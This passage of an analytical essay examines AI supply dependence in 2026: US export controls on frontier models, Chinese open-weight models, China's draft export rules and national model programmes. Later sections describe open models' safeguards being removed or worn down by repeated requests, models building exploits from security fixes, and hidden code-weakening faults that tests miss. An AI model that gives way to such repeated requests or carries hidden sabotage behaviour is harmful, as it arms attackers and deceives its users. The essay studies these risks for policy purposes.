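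Allied governments asked for an exception, and five days after the order G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" status that would get around the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the government had approved the model for US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

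The episode strongly supports the second step of the argument, because one letter cut off worldwide access to the newest models in an evening. It is weaker evidence that software work would stop, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Programmers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which did better on PortBench than any open-weight model.

### Customers whom a supplier refuses

Other customers lost access because of a company's own rules. Anthropic already refused to sell to customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by owners in unsupported regions, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. OpenAI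 does not offer ChatGPT in China either, which RTÉ says encouraged the growth of Chinese models. China is the clearest example of a country that responded to losing access by building its own models. It could do so because it has companies as large as Alibaba, which most countries don't.

Some customers never had access in the first place. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and everyone else had to use weaker models, however much they were willing to pay.

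The Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

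The ruling may not be final. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and in August a federal court in California found that a similar label, applied under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Rozenshtein also calls the Pentagon's attempt legally dubious. But if a maker's influence over its model is a risk for the American military, it is a greater risk for any other government that uses Claude, because Anthropic answers to American courts, not theirs.

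Downloaded weights solve this problem. Moonshot AI can't change a copy of K3.1 Pro on a French ministry's server, and neither the Chinese nor the American government can switch it off remotely.

### Most of the best weights are Chinese

Having a model's weights does not end dependence on the country it comes from. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, and on Raschka's general index the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

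In their foreword to the report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China, the two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think American companies are making a similar mistake with the models. They expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without saying where it came from.

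The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash's six months show that replacing a model can be slow. But a telecoms operator needs its supplier for spare parts and updates, whereas a downloaded model runs without its maker. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Airbnb keeps its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

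The chairmen make a stronger case when they warn that a model's behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. A model might, for example, write slightly weaker code in rare circumstances. Users can fine-tune the model, but they can't be sure that this removes a fault nobody has found. Researchers can't yet reliably infer a model's tendencies from its weights, and the leading Chinese developers do not publish their training data. Users can therefore change an open-weight model more easily than they can check it. The committees present no case of such a fault in their foreword, so the warning justifies testing but doesn't prove sabotage.

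Their 12 recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models and a list of the models inside each product, which they call an AI bill of materials. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert whom Smalley quotes, thinks companies will otherwise ignore security to save money. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Chinese experts, who have an interest in the outcome as the US lawmakers do, had earlier called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

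The rivalry has an advantage for third countries. A European ministry that can choose between Ergo, K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 has suppliers under three governments. If one supplier stops publishing, the ministry can switch to another without anyone's permission, though it would lose some quality.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government could also restrict the supply. In June 2026, officials began closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part.

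On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of export-controlled technologies. It adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 are banned and 26 restricted. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure.

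Ordinary open-weight models would face lighter controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, or use through websites, apps and APIs. New open-source exports would need a licence, but through a simplified procedure. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, for instance by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

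The American order of June and the Chinese draft restrict opposite things:

| | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use through an app or API | Licence needed for foreign nationals | No licence needed |
| Weights already public | None existed | No licence needed |
| New weights for anyone to download | None planned | Simplified licence |
| Status | Lifted on 30 June | Public comment closed on 15 November, final list pending |

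The Chinese draft restricts the kind of access that is more valuable to a foreign government that wants independence. It requires a licence for files, which nobody could switch off afterwards, but leaves people free to use a service that the provider can switch off.

So far the licence has not stopped releases. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Its source is a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. It also describes the licensing of open-source releases as automatic. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights under the new rules on 4 November.

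Beijing has good reasons to let open releases continue. China can't buy as many advanced chips as American companies can, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* explains that open releases partly make up for this because developers around the world improve the models for free. Open releases may also help Chinese chips compete with NVIDIA's. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds a diplomatic reason. In July China launched an international organisation for AI cooperation in Shanghai, and its bid to lead on AI rules would gain little support without models that people use around the world.

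There are also signs that China could restrict open releases. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, but it judged that the agreement on open weights may be less durable than they believe. The research firm Trivium China (2026) thought Xi Jinping's speech that month could lead to stronger controls on releasing new models and distributing weights. The most likely result is probably that ordinary models keep appearing while officials look harder at the strongest ones, which a follower most needs. Gradient Flow advises anyone whose product depends on a Chinese open model to keep a backup provider.

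### What a stored copy needs

If new releases stopped, stored copies would still work but would quickly fall behind. A state that had stored Kimi K3 in July 2026 and received nothing afterwards would have missed K3.1 Pro's large improvement in terminal work three months later. Its programmers would have been left with a model that could not finish tasks that programmers elsewhere were delegating to newer models.

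A code model can also get worse at the same work because the software it writes code for changes, as the Qiskit library did. Its owner can fine-tune it on newer code, but that takes skilled staff and hardware.

Those machines are mostly imported. The servers that can hold a model like K3.1 Pro generally use chips from NVIDIA, an American company, and the US government has blocked chip sales to China the same way it cut off Fable 5. A buyer who chooses Huawei's systems relies on China for both the chips and the model. Like weights, chips can't easily be taken back once a customer owns them. A country that bought enough chips could run its stored models for years, until the chips broke or became too slow to be useful.

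Rented machines give less protection than owned ones, because a cloud company can close an account, and its government can order it to. Customers can at least move an open-weight model to another company. In June, Fable 5's customers could not do this.

Skilled staff are also hard to keep. The Commerce Department's June order would have denied Anthropic's foreign researchers access to the company's best models, and Rozenshtein warned that a lasting control of that kind would make it very difficult for American companies to recruit abroad. That could help other countries keep some of their researchers, if they can pay them and provide enough computing power.

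### France, Switzerland, the EU and South Korea

Several governments have decided they need their own models, but most have spent far less than the companies they want to be independent of.

France has the strongest of them, although it comes from a private company. Mistral AI raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, with ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, as the main investor. Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026, has about a trillion weights. In Amazon's tests, it solved less than half as many tasks as Claude Opus 5.5 on both Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Amazon's general software tasks.

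Comparing Large 4 with GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026, better shows how far it lags in time. Large 4 clearly beat GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about equalled it on the very long tasks, and trailed it by 16 points on the general software tasks. So France has a model that is roughly as good at programming as the best American models were six months earlier. That is good enough for many purposes, but not for an agency that wants AI agents to rebuild large systems, since Large 4 solved fewer than one in ten of the very long tasks.

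Switzerland prioritised openness over performance with Apertus, a fully open model released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Its two federal technology institutes, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the national supercomputing centre. The work was part of a larger programme that had over 20 million Swiss francs in grants, plus time on the public supercomputer Alps.

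The Swiss team trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus on 15 trillion tokens. By Epoch AI's rule for training computation, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as much as the first training stage of Z.ai's GLM-5. But GLM-5 is a mixture of experts with ten times as many weights, and Z.ai followed the first stage with long reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The Swiss team fine-tuned Apertus to follow instructions and emphasised results in many languages rather than in code. The comparison suggests that a small country can provide the computing for a respectable base model but falls short in the later work, which needs training environments, engineers and many failed experiments.

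The European Union is funding both open models and the data centres to run them. OpenEuroLLM, a project of about 20 organisations that began in 2025, has €37.4 million to build open models for Europe's languages, about 2% of what Mistral raised in a single funding round. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a much larger fund, of €20 billion, for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If a chip costs $40,000, the chips for one centre would cost $4 billion, most of which would probably go to NVIDIA. The centres would let Europe control where its models run, but not who makes the chips.

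South Korea defines independence more strictly than any of these. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national models, with a budget of 530 billion won (about $390 million), and asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign ones. In January 2026 it eliminated from the program the cloud business of the internet company Naver, whose model reused an image-reading component from Alibaba's Qwen. SK Telecom, which remained, had built a model with 519 billion weights, between Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 in size.

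Airbnb would have had no objection to Naver's approach. Naver adapts Qwen and runs it itself, which gives it nearly as much control over daily use as it would have with its own model. The Korean rule makes sense only for a state that fears hidden behaviour in foreign weights, or wants to be able to build the next model if foreign ones are no longer available. The second reason seems better, because downloading models doesn't teach a country how to train them.

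### Weights that nobody can recall

Within a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the two House chairmen, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China that ran on an open-weight DeepSeek model.

Programming skill is hard to separate from hacking skill, because a model that can find and repair a fault in a large program has learned much of what it takes to exploit that fault. If open-weight code models catch up with closed ones, free hacking tools will therefore improve too.

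AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the means to detect misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. The House chairmen say that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The British testers didn't need to remove DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards. The model occasionally refused their hacking tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a compiled program functions, but it complied after a few repeated attempts.

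Such attacks can also be cheap. AISI tested models on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps and, AISI estimates, about 20 hours of a human expert's time. At list prices, one long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far than the others.

In October Epoch AI showed a more direct danger. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which worked out how to exploit the flaws they repaired and built attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It succeeded against six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Anyone with GLM-5.3's weights could do the same, and no provider would see the requests.

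The longer closed models stay ahead, the more time people with access to the best ones have to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same skills. In July 2026 AISI put the lag at four to seven months, and in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The House chairmen think it is shorter. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest model was comparable at building complete attacks to Claude Mythos Preview, from five months earlier, and conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But five months is within AISI's range and close to Epoch AI's, so the three sources disagree less about the lag than about whether it leaves enough time.

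All of these figures are uncertain. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so real networks may be harder to attack. Its testers also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, which probably makes the lag look slightly longer than it is. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI would not predict how soon open-weight models would match them.

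Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American AI companies are "clearly worried" about competition and would otherwise have little reason to lobby against open models. He may be right about their motives, but that doesn't reduce the hacking risk. A stronger argument for open weights is that closed models' safeguards also fail, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. But Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off, which Z.ai can't do with GLM-5.3.

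AISI also lists benefits of open-weight models, including safety research that needs access to the weights, some of it AISI's own. It suggests combining several precautions in training, safeguards, auditing and access, but does not call for an end to open releases. It admits that no current approach guarantees safety. The House chairmen, who describe the danger in the strongest terms, also want more American open-weight models. A ban on open releases in one country would not remove GLM-5.3 or its existing copies from circulation.

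The strongest reply is that only some defenders get to use the closed models' head start. When the US government began to restore access to Mythos 5 in June, the approved users were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A Korean bank or a French hospital that wanted to search its own systems for weaknesses could not count on getting access. An open-weight model is weaker, and attackers have it too, but those defenders can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides.
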